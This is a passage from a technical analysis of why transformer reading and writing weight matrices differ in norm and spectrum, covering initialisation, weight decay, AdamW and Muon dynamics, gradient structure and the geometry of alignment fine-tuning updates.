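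Garbers and Oh tested whether the shape of the spectrum carries what a model has learned. They initialised a model the size of GPT-2 medium with norms and spectra that imitated those of trained checkpoints. After 90,000 training steps, its validation perplexity was 22.24, compared with 21.68 for the standard initialisation. They used a single seed, and the imitation was not close, because their formula concentrates the spectra most in the first blocks, while the trained checkpoints are most concentrated in the last. Still, a model initialised with non-embedding weights copied from a Chinese GPT-2 model matched the standard perplexity of 21.68. Those weights had a trained model's singular vectors as well as its singular values.

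## Testing initial scale, weight decay and the optimiser as causes

Reading and writing matrices could differ because of what a model learns, or only because of how it is trained. The scale of the initial weights, weight decay and the optimiser are three aspects of training that could cause the difference. Each leads to predictions that can be compared with trained checkpoints.

### Seven initialisations of the same model

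In a 24-block model, GPT-2's initialisation makes the weights in the writing matrices about seven times smaller than those in the reading matrices, and this factor is the same in every block. Initial scale could therefore cause a gap between the two groups, but not a rise with depth.

Weight decay also erases the initial weights over time. At each step, AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ and adds an update computed from the gradients. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. After $T$ steps, the share of the initial weights that remains is

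$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda) \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\Big).$$

Garbers and Oh used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, a weight decay of 0.1 and 90,000 steps. With these values, weight decay would shrink the contribution of the initial weights to 7% of its original size if the learning rate stayed constant, and to 26% if the rate fell to zero along a cosine curve.

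They trained their 24-block model seven times on about 6 billion tokens, changing only the initialisation. The last column gives accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

| Scheme | Initial weights | Validation perplexity | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | standard deviation 0.02, writing matrices scaled down | 21.68 | 80.0 |
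| High standard deviation | 0.08 in place of 0.02 | 22.20 | 80.9 |
| No residual scaling | writing matrices also start at 0.02 | 21.95 | 80.8 |
| Pretrained reuse | copied from a Chinese GPT-2, except the token embeddings | 21.68 | 80.9 |
| Magnitude | reading norms fall with depth, writing norms rise | 22.06 | 76.2 |
| Magnitude and spectrum | the same, with more concentrated spectra | 22.24 | 80.6 |
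| Realistic scale | the same, with each matrix type scaled to match trained models | 21.93 | 80.0 |

The last three schemes start the model with a rough copy of the depth profile found in trained checkpoints. None of them beat the standard scheme on validation perplexity, and the magnitude scheme did clearly worse on grammar. Training partly overwrote these initial profiles. The final checkpoints moved towards the curves of other trained models but still differed from one another, especially in the scale of each matrix type.

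The run without residual scaling removed the initial gap between reading and writing matrices. Its perplexity was 1.2% higher than that of the standard run, and its grammar score was slightly better. A model of this size can therefore train well without the gap. With one seed per scheme, the small increase in perplexity may be chance. It may also be due to the first updates rather than the norms themselves, because those updates were about seven times longer relative to the embeddings in this run.

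These results make initial scale an unlikely cause of the rise in the norms of the writing matrices. The standard initialisation scheme gives these matrices the same norm in every block, so training must have created the rise in any model that used the scheme. Initial scale can still account for part of the difference between two checkpoints if training was short or weight decay was weak.

### A conserved difference between $W_V$ and $W_O$

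If training follows the plain gradient in very small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow, we can calculate exactly what happens to an initial gap in norm between the two matrices of an OV product.

The loss $L$ depends on a head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through their product. Let $G$ be the derivative of $L$ with respect to $W_O W_V$. By the chain rule, the derivatives with respect to the two factors are $G W_V^\top$ for $W_O$ and $W_O^\top G$ for $W_V$. Under gradient flow, each matrix changes at a rate equal to minus its derivative, so

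$$\frac{d}{dt}\|W_O\|_F^2 = -2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(W_O^\top G\, W_V^\top\big), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\|W_V\|_F^2 = -2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(W_V^\top W_O^\top G\big).$$

The two traces are equal because moving a factor from one end of a product to the other does not change the product's trace. The squared norms therefore grow or shrink by the same amount, and their difference $D = \|W_V\|_F^2 - \|W_O\|_F^2$ stays at its initial value.

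A conserved difference between squared norms matters less as the norms grow. In a model of GPT-2 medium's size, a head's $W_V$ starts with a squared norm of 26.2 and its $W_O$ with 0.5. If the squared norm of $W_O$ grows to 50, that of $W_V$ grows to 75.7. The ratio of the norms then falls from 6.9 to 1.23, even without weight decay.

L2 decay of strength $c$ adds $\frac{c}{2}(\|W_V\|_F^2 + \|W_O\|_F^2)$ to the loss. Each matrix then also shrinks at the rate $c$ times itself, which adds $-2c\|W_V\|_F^2$ to one equation and $-2c\|W_O\|_F^2$ to the other. Subtracting them gives

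$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -2cD, \qquad D(t) = D(0)\, e^{-2ct}.$$

Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and $c = 0.1$, 14% of the difference remains after 33,000 steps. This idealisation therefore predicts equal norms for $W_V$ and $W_O$ in every head of a model trained for long enough.

The prediction applies to the raw matrices, before gain folding, with any value bias counted as an extra column of $W_V$. It also holds for $W_Q$ and $W_K$. In a SwiGLU or ReLU MLP, it holds for each neuron's row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and column of $W_{\text{out}}$, but GELU lacks the rescaling symmetry that the prediction follows from.

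Grouped-query attention changes the prediction. If four heads share one $W_V$, the conserved quantity is the squared norm of $W_V$ minus the sum of the squared norms of the four $W_O$ matrices. Weight decay then makes $\|W_V\|_F^2$ equal to that sum, so a typical entry of $W_O$ should be half as large as a typical entry of $W_V$. Under this idealisation, grouping the heads is enough to make the entries of a writing matrix smaller than those of a reading matrix.

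Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove the stronger result that the whole matrix $W_O^\top W_O - W_V W_V^\top$ shrinks as $e^{-2ct}$. Once it reaches zero, $W_O$ and $W_V$ have the same singular values, so gradient flow with weight decay leaves no difference between the reading and writing spectra of a single head.

The stacked matrices can have different spectra even if $W_V$ and $W_O$ have equal spectra within each head. Suppose each of 16 heads has a largest singular value of 1 in both matrices. If all 16 read most strongly from the same stream direction, the stacked $W_V$ has a singular value of $\sqrt{16} = 4$ in that direction. If they write to 16 perpendicular directions, the largest singular value of the stacked $W_O$ can stay at 1. The strong outliers that Staats and colleagues found in Pythia's $W_V$, but not in its $W_O$,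 are therefore compatible with equal spectra in every head.

### Do trained models have equal norms?

AdamW divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so the two traces no longer match and $D$ can change even without weight decay.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with AdamW to recall which token had been paired with another. The difference between $W_O^\top W_O$ and $W_V W_V^\top$ approached zero, and it did so faster with stronger weight decay. They varied only the decay on the attention layers, so this is good evidence that decay balances $W_O$ and $W_V$, at least in a small model.

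They also examined LLaMA 2 7B. In the first head of each layer, the squared norm of each row of $W_V$ mostly matched that of the corresponding column of $W_O$. They also compared $\frac{1}{2}(\|W_V\|_F^2 + \|W_O\|_F^2)$ with the sum of the singular values of $W_O W_V$. The first is never smaller than the second, and equals it when the matrices are balanced. The two were nearly equal in every head.

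The second check is weaker than it looks because each head's value matrix in this model is 128 × 4096, and the rows of such a wide matrix are nearly perpendicular even when its entries are random. Two independent random matrices of this shape with equal norms would satisfy the tested equality to within about 1%. The match between individual rows and columns is more informative.

In the deep layers of Pythia 410M, the norms of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ start nearly equal but drift far apart. This departs from the prediction, since under gradient flow a difference of zero stays at zero, with or without weight decay. The conserved quantity also includes the query and key biases, which might account for part of the difference. Any remainder must come from AdamW's scaling, gradient noise or the finite step size. Equal norms are therefore a useful reference point, but a model trained with AdamW may not have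 them.

### The norm at which AdamW settles

A second idealisation fits AdamW better. It treats the updates to a weight $w$ as noise:

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w_t - \eta\, u_t,$$

where the $u_t$ are uncorrelated with one another, average to zero and have root-mean-square size $u$. Squaring and averaging removes the cross term:

$$\mathbb{E}[w_{t+1}^2] = (1 - \eta\lambda)^2\, \mathbb{E}[w_t^2] + \eta^2 u^2 .$$

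The size of $w$ stops changing when the noise adds as much as the decay removes. That happens when $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \eta^2u^2/(2\eta\lambda - \eta^2\lambda^2)$. The second term of the denominator is negligible, so the root-mean-square entry is

$$w_{\text{eq}} \approx u\,\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}} .$$

With $\eta = 3 \times 10^{-4}$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $u = 1$, this gives $\sqrt{0.0015} \approx 0.039$. The contribution of the initial weights decays over about $1/(\eta\lambda) \approx 33{,}000$ steps. By then, a weight that started near zero has reached 93% of this size.

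*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) derives the same balance for whole weight vectors and for several optimisers. For AdamW, the result depends on neither the gradient norm nor the layer, because Adam divides the gradient by its own size. The predicted entry size is therefore the same for $W_Q$, $W_O$, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, and the same in every block.

The following values come from this recurrence with $u = 1$. They show how quickly differences in initial scale should disappear.

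| Initial entry size | After 33,000 steps, constant rate | After 90,000 steps, constant rate | After 90,000 steps, cosine to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0029 | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| 0.02 | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| 0.08 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.035 |

The first two rows represent writing matrices with and without GPT-2's residual scaling. Their sevenfold difference shrinks to about 2% after 33,000 steps at a constant learning rate or 90,000 steps with a cosine schedule. Under the cosine schedule, the reading matrices of the run that started at 0.08 would still be about 20% larger than those of the standard run. This agrees with the finding that training partly overwrote the initial profiles.

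The balance of $W_V$ and $W_O$ in LLaMA 2 7B cannot distinguish gradient flow from the AdamW baseline, because both predict equal norms when each query head has its own value matrix. With four query heads per value head, gradient flow predicts that a typical entry of $W_V$ is twice as large as one of $W_O$, while the AdamW baseline predicts that they are equal. Measuring root-mean-square entries in a Llama 3 model, which groups its heads this way, would help show which idealisation is closer.

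### Assumptions that fail

The most fragile assumption is that updates have no average component along the existing weights. Suppose that they push $w$ outward by an average of $m$ per step before multiplication by the learning rate. The balance becomes $\lambda w^2 = mw + \eta u^2/2$, with the solution

$$w_{\text{eq}} = \frac{m + \sqrt{m^2 + 2\eta\lambda u^2}}{2\lambda} .$$

For the values above, an outward push of $m = 0.004$ raises the entry size from 0.039 to 0.064. The push is only 0.4% of the size of the noise, but it always points the same way, whereas the noise mostly cancels. A slightly stronger push in later blocks could therefore make the norms of the writing matrices rise with depth, even though every matrix had the same learning rate and decay.

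Kosson and colleagues describe such a push as a change in the effective weight decay, which an outward push weakens and an inward push strengthens. There is no push if a normalisation layer makes the output independent of the weights' scale, because the gradient is then perpendicular to the weights. Ordinary transformer matrices lack this property. When Kosson and colleagues normalised the weights of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model to give them this property, the angle by which the weights turned per step converged to the predicted value. Without that normalisation, the angle was still often close to the prediction. But comparing reading and writing matrices depends on the norm, and the predicted norm can be wrong even when the predicted angle is right.

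Later papers differ on how much the noise affects the norm. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that the part of the update perpendicular to the weights contributes insignificantly to the norm in pre-norm transformers like Llama 3. If so, the outward push is almost all that balances the decay, and the entry size is about $m/\lambda$. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) found that $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$ mainly determines the overall size of a matrix's singular values and hardly changes the shape of the spectrum. Multiplying the learning rate and the decay by the same factor left the singular values nearly unchanged.

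These findings are hard to reconcile. Doubling both the learning rate $\eta$ and the weight decay $\lambda$ leaves $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$ the same but halves $m/\lambda$, unless the push $m$ also doubles. The scaling result therefore favours the noise baseline as an account of the overall scale. It does not show that the baseline is accurate for each matrix type, because the same rescaling would leave a fixed ratio between two types unchanged. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (2025) argues that the recurrence does not accurately predict real weight norms, but that its equilibrium value is still informative.

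Momentum invites a mistake in choosing $u$. Adam averages gradients over several steps, which makes each update smaller but also makes consecutive updates similar. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and purely random gradients, the size of a single update is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{1.9}} \approx 0.23$$

times the learning rate. Entering 0.23 for $u$ gives an equilibrium entry of 0.009, which is 4.4 times too small, because the formula assumes uncorrelated updates. The correct value is $u = 1$, since each gradient's effects over all later steps add up to a full-sized update. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) keeps the smaller update but adds the correlation explicitly, which leads back to the same norm. By contrast, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the smaller update and neglects the correlation, so its formula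 underestimates the norm by this factor.

The learning rate is also rarely constant. As it falls, the equilibrium norm falls too, but the weights can only shrink as fast as the decay allows. Kosson and colleagues saw this push weights out of equilibrium late in the training of an image classifier. AdamC, a variant of AdamW, avoids the problem by lowering the decay $\lambda$ in proportion to the learning rate $\eta$. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) explains that at equilibrium the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm is $\sqrt{2\lambda/\eta}$, so it increases as $\eta$ falls unless $\lambda$ falls too. So two models with the same peak rate and decay can end up with different norms if their schedules differ.

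The baseline is still a useful first check on a checkpoint. If a model's $W_O$ and $W_Q$ both have entries near the predicted size, their norms give little information about what the model learned. If one of them has entries twice as large, the shared training recipe cannot explain the difference, and an influence that depends on the matrix's role becomes a likely cause.

### Norms over the course of training

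The two idealisations mostly concern where norms end up. Saved checkpoints also show how they get there.

In the Pythia models, Conjecture found that the norms of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ rise quickly, peak between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then fall. The fall is smaller in larger models, and at 1.3 billion parameters the curve looks more like a plateau. The attention matrices follow broadly the same pattern but vary much more between blocks. The norm of the token embeddings also rises quickly and then slowly falls.

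Conjecture suggests that the weights start far below the scale that the task requires, and that weight decay shrinks them once the model has formed its main representations. The AdamW baseline gives a simpler explanation, which is that the falling learning rate alone can make the norms rise, peak and fall. With a constant learning rate, a norm that starts below its equilibrium rises towards it without overshooting. With a cosine schedule and the settings used above, entries in the recurrence grow from 0.02 to a peak of 0.034 after about 29,000 of 90,000 steps, then shrink to 0.029.

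This account also fits the smaller fall in larger models if their product of learning rate and weight decay is smaller, because their weights then shrink more slowly. It doesn't explain why some attention blocks grow so much more than others. All blocks have the same schedule, so those differences probably come from the gradients.

Conjecture also considers whether larger normalisation gains might make up for the shrinking weights. Folding the gains into $W_{\text{in}}$ would show whether they do so there, but no gain follows $W_{\text{out}}$, so the fall in its norm needs another explanation.

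OLMo 7B 0724, from the research institute Ai2, is a useful comparison because its normalisation layers have no learned gains. Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, found that the combined norm of all its weights except the embeddings fell steadily throughout pretraining. This contradicts earlier work on T5, whose norm grew during training. Merrill lists weight decay, the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser and model size as possible reasons for the difference.

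OLMo has no gains, so growing gains cannot have compensated for the fall. Under the AdamW baseline, the weights would shrink steadily if they started above their equilibrium size or if the updates pushed them inward on average. Merrill also found that the residual stream shrank in all but the final layer. Shrinking writing matrices would have this effect, and if the embeddings shrank with them, much of the change would not affect the model's output.

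A single norm for the whole model cannot show whether the norms of the reading and writing matrices fell at the same rate. It also hides changes within matrices, such as in OLMo, where the largest weights moved further from the median even as the total norm fell. Plotting the root-mean-square entry of each matrix type over the saved checkpoints, together with the value from the AdamW recurrence, would separate the effect of the schedule from differences between the reading and writing matrices.

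### Weight decay and rank

Weight decay can also change the spectrum of $W_O W_V$. Once $W_V$ and $W_O$ are balanced, $\|W_V\|_F^2 + \|W_O\|_F^2$ equals twice the sum of the singular values of $W_O W_V$. Decay on the two factors therefore penalises that sum, which tends to push small singular values to zero.

Kobayashi and colleagues derive the effect of weight decay on a two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Decay of strength $c$ reduces each target singular value by $c$, or to zero if it is smaller than $c$. If the targets are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a decay of 0.4 leaves 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. In a single-matrix network, the same decay would divide all five targets by 1.4 and leave the rank unchanged.

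They then trained language models with 125 million parameters and measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. Stronger weight decay on the attention layers clearly lowered the rank of both the QK and OV products, with a visible effect at the common setting of 0.1. Attention decay made little difference to test perplexity. With an MLP decay of 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 with a decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25.

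*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker effect at the usual setting. The study varied the weight decay of Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters, a decay of 0.1 left the QK and OV products nearly at full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the QK product but hardly changed that of the OV product. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the OV product stayed stable up to a decay of 1.0 and collapsed at higher values, along with the model's performance.

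The balancing argument applies equally to both products, so it does not explain why one is so much more sensitive. Perhaps the small singular values of the OV product reduce the loss enough to persist despite the penalty, while those of the QK product do not. This would fit the damage that Dewage and colleagues caused by removing small singular values from $W_V$.

Strong decay thus separates $W_Q$ and $W_K$ from $W_V$ and $W_O$, as the outlier counts do, rather than separating reading matrices from writing matrices. Weight decay is a poor explanation for a spectral difference between $W_V$ and $W_O$, because balancing would remove that difference. It is also a poor explanation for any large loss of rank in a model trained with a decay of 0.1.

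### Muon, AdamW and the time at which spectra settle

Optimisers differ in how evenly they update the directions of a matrix. Adam rescales each entry separately, so an update can still be much stronger along some singular directions than others. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, sets all the singular values of an averaged gradient to approximately one before applying it, so every direction receives an update of about the same size. This should give flatter spectra.

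In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) compared the two. They trained models of 6 to 87 million parameters, with and without MLPs, on up to 105 billion tokens, and tuned the learning rate for each combination of architecture and optimiser. At several points in training, they measured the stable rank of every matrix and averaged it over layers.

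The stable ranks of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ settled within the first quarter of training with both optimisers, but they were two to three times higher with Muon than with AdamW. The choice of optimiser did not have this effect on $W_V$. In attention-only models, it affected $W_O$ about as much as $W_Q$.

The stable rank of the main writing matrix, however, kept growing for as long as the learning rate stayed high, and shrank only when the rate was lowered at the end of training. This matrix was $W_{\text{out}}$ in models with MLPs and $W_O$ in attention-only models. Only some writing matrices therefore show late growth in stable rank. If Ndubuaku and colleagues' interpretation is right, it occurs in whichever matrix supplies most of what the model stores in its weights.

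They support that interpretation with the models' performance. An attention-only model's validation loss was only 0.27% higher than that of a standard model with the same number of parameters, and the difference was mostly on tokens that were hard to predict from the preceding text. This shows that MLPs are useful for recalling knowledge, but does not directly show that the added rank contains that knowledge.

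The added rank could also come from noise. A high learning rate constantly adds small random components in many directions, which raises the stable rank, and weight decay removes them once the learning rate falls. To distinguish noise from stored knowledge, one could average several checkpoints from the period with a high learning rate, which would partly cancel independent noise but preserve the knowledge. If the average had a much lower stable rank than the individual checkpoints, noise would be the better explanation.

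Ndubuaku and colleagues bound how fast Muon can change a spectrum. Every singular value of the update is about $\eta$, so no singular value of the matrix can move by more than about $\eta$ per step. The bound does not explain why $W_Q$ and $W_K$ settle early. With the paper's Muon learning rate of 0.02, it allows a total change of 2,000 over 100,000 steps, and it also applies to the writing matrices, which keep changing.

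The flatter spectra did not improve predictions. After 30 billion tokens, the attention-only models had a validation loss of 2.113 with Muon and 2.110 with AdamW. For models with MLPs, the figures were 2.093 and 2.095. Models that predict text almost equally well can thus differ two- to threefold in the stable rank of $W_Q$. When two models were trained with different optimisers, a difference of this size is weak evidence about what they have learned. However, the models were small, and all but one matched pair were trained on the same synthetic text.

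*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spectra of all matrix types settle early in GPT-2 and Llama-style models with up to 2 billion parameters, while the weights themselves keep moving. This seems to contradict the late growth in writing matrices. In GPT-2 small, the spectra settled after about 1,000 steps, when the loss began to fall more slowly. Muon showed the same pattern, with changes about ten times smaller than Adam's from then on.

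The disagreement may come from the measure. Zhang and colleagues compare the list of singular values at each step with the final list by taking the cosine between them. This gives little weight to any single value, so a spectrum can look settled while its stable rank is still changing. For example, if the largest singular value of a random 1024 × 1024 matrix with entries of standard deviation 0.02 doubles from 1.28 to 2.56, the cosine between the old and new lists is 0.998, but the stable rank falls from 256 to 65. Plotting stable rank and effective rank for each matrix type would better show when the spectra of two groups diverge, provided that runs are compared only at the same point in their learning-rate schedules.

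## Tracing the difference to the two sides of the gradient

AdamW applies the same rule to every weight matrix, so once the effect of initial scale has faded, any difference between reading and writing matrices must come from their gradients. A matrix's gradient has an input side and an output side. The residual stream is on the input side for reading matrices and on the output side for writing matrices.

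### The gradient as a sum over tokens

Suppose a matrix $W$ turns an input $a_t$ into an output $z_t = W a_t$ for each token $t$. The upstream gradient $\delta_t$ is the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to $z_t$. Raising the entry $W_{ij}$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises entry $i$ of every output by $\epsilon\, a_{t,j}$, which changes the loss by $\epsilon \sum_t \delta_{t,i}\, a_{t,j}$. Collecting these derivatives for all entries gives

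$$G = \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_t \delta_t\, a_t^\top .$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix of rank one whose rows are all multiples of $a_t$ and whose columns are all multiples of $\delta_t$. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) used this form to prove that the gradient's rank cannot exceed the number of tokens.

For a reading matrix, $a_t$ is the normalised residual stream. For a writing matrix, $\delta_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the stream itself, because adding an update to the stream passes the gradient back unchanged.

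| Matrix | Input $a_t$ | Upstream gradient $\delta_t$ | Factor in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | normalised stream | gradient of the query, key or value | $a_t$ |
| $W_{\text{in}}$, $W_{\text{gate}}$ | normalised stream | gradient of the hidden units | $a_t$ |
| $W_O$ | averaged values of the heads | gradient of the stream | $\delta_t$ |
| $W_{\text{out}}$ | neuron activations | gradient of the stream | $\delta_t$ |

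If the upstream gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated, have mean zero and are unrelated to the activations, the cross terms between tokens vanish on average. The size of a reading gradient along a stream direction $v$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|G v\|^2 = \sum_t \|\delta_t\|^2\, (a_t \cdot v)^2 .$$

The reading gradient is large in the directions along which the activations are large. With the roles exchanged, the corresponding formula for a writing matrix is

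$$\mathbb{E}\,\|G^\top v\|^2 = \sum_t \|a_t\|^2\, (\delta_t \cdot v)^2 ,$$

so a writing gradient is large where the upstream gradients are large.

A two-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Take two tokens with inputs $a_1 = (3, 1)$ and $a_2 = (3, -1)$ and upstream gradients $\delta_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\delta_2 = (0, 1)$. The gradient is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

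If $W$ is a reading matrix, its columns correspond to stream directions. The gradient's columns have squared norms of 18 and 2, so 90% of the gradient lies along the first stream direction. If $W$ is a writing matrix, its rows correspond to stream directions instead, and the same gradient is spread evenly over the stream because both rows have a squared norm of 10.

In an MLP, a gradient step adds copies of the layer's inputs to the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$, or subtracts them, and moves the output of $W_{\text{out}}$ towards the embedding of the target token. Katz and colleagues call these two effects "imprint" and "shift". They derived them for a single edited prompt and left out normalisation layers. In ordinary training, thousands of tokens contribute to each step, and many of their contributions cancel.

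Real activations are strongly concentrated, like the inputs in the example. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, prove that in a randomly initialised transformer, the stable rank of the normalised stream has an upper bound that depends on depth and token frequencies but not on width. They also found that the neuron activations entering $W_{\text{out}}$ in a small GPT model had a low stable rank throughout training. The gradients of writing matrices are therefore also concentrated on their input side, but that side lies in neuron space. The contrast between reading and writing matrices applies only to the side that faces the stream.

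### Relative subspace fraction

To measure this concentration, Ruscio and Thompson choose a subspace of the stream with $k$ dimensions and compute the share of a matrix's squared norm that lies in it. Let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace. The share is $\|WP\|_F^2/\|W\|_F^2$ for a reading matrix and $\|PW\|_F^2/\|W\|_F^2$ for a writing matrix. A randomly oriented matrix has an expected share of $k/d$, so the relative subspace fraction (RSF) of a reading matrix is

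$$\mathrm{RSF} = \frac{\|WP\|_F^2 / \|W\|_F^2}{k/d} .$$

An RSF of 1 means no preference for the subspace, and the maximum is $d/k$. In the example, the first stream direction has an RSF of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for the reading matrix and 1 for the writing matrix.

RSF can make a small share look large. If the subspace spans 50 of 4,096 directions, a random matrix has 1.2% of its squared norm there, so an RSF of 2 means a share of only 2.4%. Quoting the raw share next to the ratio avoids this misreading.

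Ruscio and Thompson use two main subspaces, each with 50 dimensions. The input subspace contains the directions along which a layer's normalised input varies most on sample text, usually from the WikiText-2 collection of Wikipedia articles. The prediction subspace contains the top right singular vectors of the unembedding matrix, which are the residual stream directions that change the output scores most.

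### Fourteen alignment updates

Alignment here means the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Ruscio and Thompson subtracted base weights from aligned weights in 14 comparisons covering seven base models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families. The aligned models were trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse responses, or ORPO, which combines the two in a single stage.

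The updates to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ had a mean RSF of 2.08 in the input subspace, while the updates to $W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ had a mean RSF of 1.10 in the prediction subspace, close to random. The next table gives the six SFT comparisons for which Ruscio and Thompson report every type of reading matrix.

| Model | $W_Q$, $W_K$ (input) | $W_V$ (input) | $W_{\text{gate}}$ (input) | $W_{\text{in}}$ (input) | $W_O$, $W_{\text{out}}$ (prediction) |
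|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.15 | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.14 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 2.17 | 1.48 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.59 | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.76 | 1.27 | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.59 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.13 |

The 14 comparisons are not independent. For example, Tulu-3-8B appears once after SFT and once after SFT followed by DPO, and its reading values are nearly equal (2.17 and 2.18) because SFT supplies most of the combined update. A test that counts each base model once still gives $p = 0.008$, the smallest value possible with seven models, because the reading contrast has the same sign in all of them. The pattern also holds for the DPO stage alone, isolated by subtracting the SFT weights. The RSF there is 2.08 for reading and 1.15 for writing in Tulu, and 2.67 and 1.29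 in OLMo 2.

The ORPO versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B are exceptions. Their reading RSFs are only 1.33 and 1.22, slightly below the RSFs of their writing matrices in the same input subspace. Over all 14 comparisons, the writing updates have an average RSF of 1.28 in the input subspace and 1.10 in the prediction subspace. They are therefore weakly concentrated in the input subspace, more so than in the directions that affect the output scores most.

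The values depend on the measurement. The SFT update of Mistral-7B has a reading RSF of 2.59, 2.22 or 1.77 in three runs that all used WikiText-2. Replacing WikiText-2 with instruction data raises the 2.22 to about 3.2. All four values are well above 1, so the preference holds across these measurements. But a difference of 0.5 between two models means little unless both were measured in the same run.

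The table also shows that concentrated activations cannot fully explain the difference. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ in a block receive the same inputs, yet $W_V$ has a far lower RSF. Something else must reduce the concentration in $W_V$ or preserve it in $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The candidates are the upstream gradients, which weight the tokens differently for each matrix, and the optimiser.

### The same pattern without alignment

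In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Ruscio and Thompson presented the pattern as a difference between pretraining and alignment. They said that updates to the reading matrices follow the activations under any objective, while updates to the writing matrices enter the prediction subspace only when the loss gives each example a sharp enough gradient, with next-token prediction as the standard case. In the October 2026 version, they instead attribute the pattern to the stage of training.

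The evidence for this change comes from Pythia-410M, whose stream has width 1,024. Between steps 128,000 and 143,000, the last part of its ordinary pretraining, the updates to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ had a mean RSF of 3.30 in the input subspace, which contained 16% of their squared norm. The writing updates were again only weakly concentrated in the prediction subspace. The model was still learning to predict the next token, so the loss alone cannot determine whether writing updates enter that subspace.

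In a controlled experiment, Ruscio and Thompson trained the final checkpoint with 64 steps of SFT as a warm-up, then split it into three branches and trained each for 128 more steps. One branch used next-token prediction on WikiText-2, one continued with SFT and one used DPO, each with three random seeds. All three branches showed the same pattern, although they changed the model's behaviour in different ways. Training on WikiText-2 lowered the loss on that dataset and raised it on the preferred responses, while SFT lowered the loss on those responses.

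The DPO branch is the weakest part of the experiment. Training should have widened the gap in probability between better and worse responses, but it did so on only 46% to 56% of held-out pairs, which is about chance. The branch therefore shows the direction of updates under the DPO loss, but not during successful alignment. There is also a problem with the continued-pretraining branch, which trained on the same kind of text that defined the input subspace. This may have raised its reading RSF.

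The October explanation fits these results better than the May one. But the late-pretraining interval and the branches all come from one small model, and 128 steps are far fewer than a real alignment run takes.

### Why queries and keys differ from each other

The mean RSF in late pretraining was 3.30, but the RSF was 5.04 for $W_Q$ and 1.57 for $W_K$. Both matrices read the same stream, so this gap must come from how attention uses their outputs.

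Consider the QK product $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, which gives the score $s_{ij} = \hat{x}_i^\top M \hat{x}_j/\sqrt{d_h}$ between a query at token $i$ and a key at token $j$. Let $\beta_{ij}$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $s_{ij}$, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$. The gradient with respect to the product is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M} = \sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij}\, \hat{x}_i \hat{x}_j^\top .$$

Both vectors in each term are activations, and the upstream gradient enters only through the number $\beta_{ij}$. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, derive the update in this form. The chain rule then gives the gradients of the two factors:

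$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = \sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij}\, k_j \hat{x}_i^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_K} = \sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij}\, q_i \hat{x}_j^\top .$$

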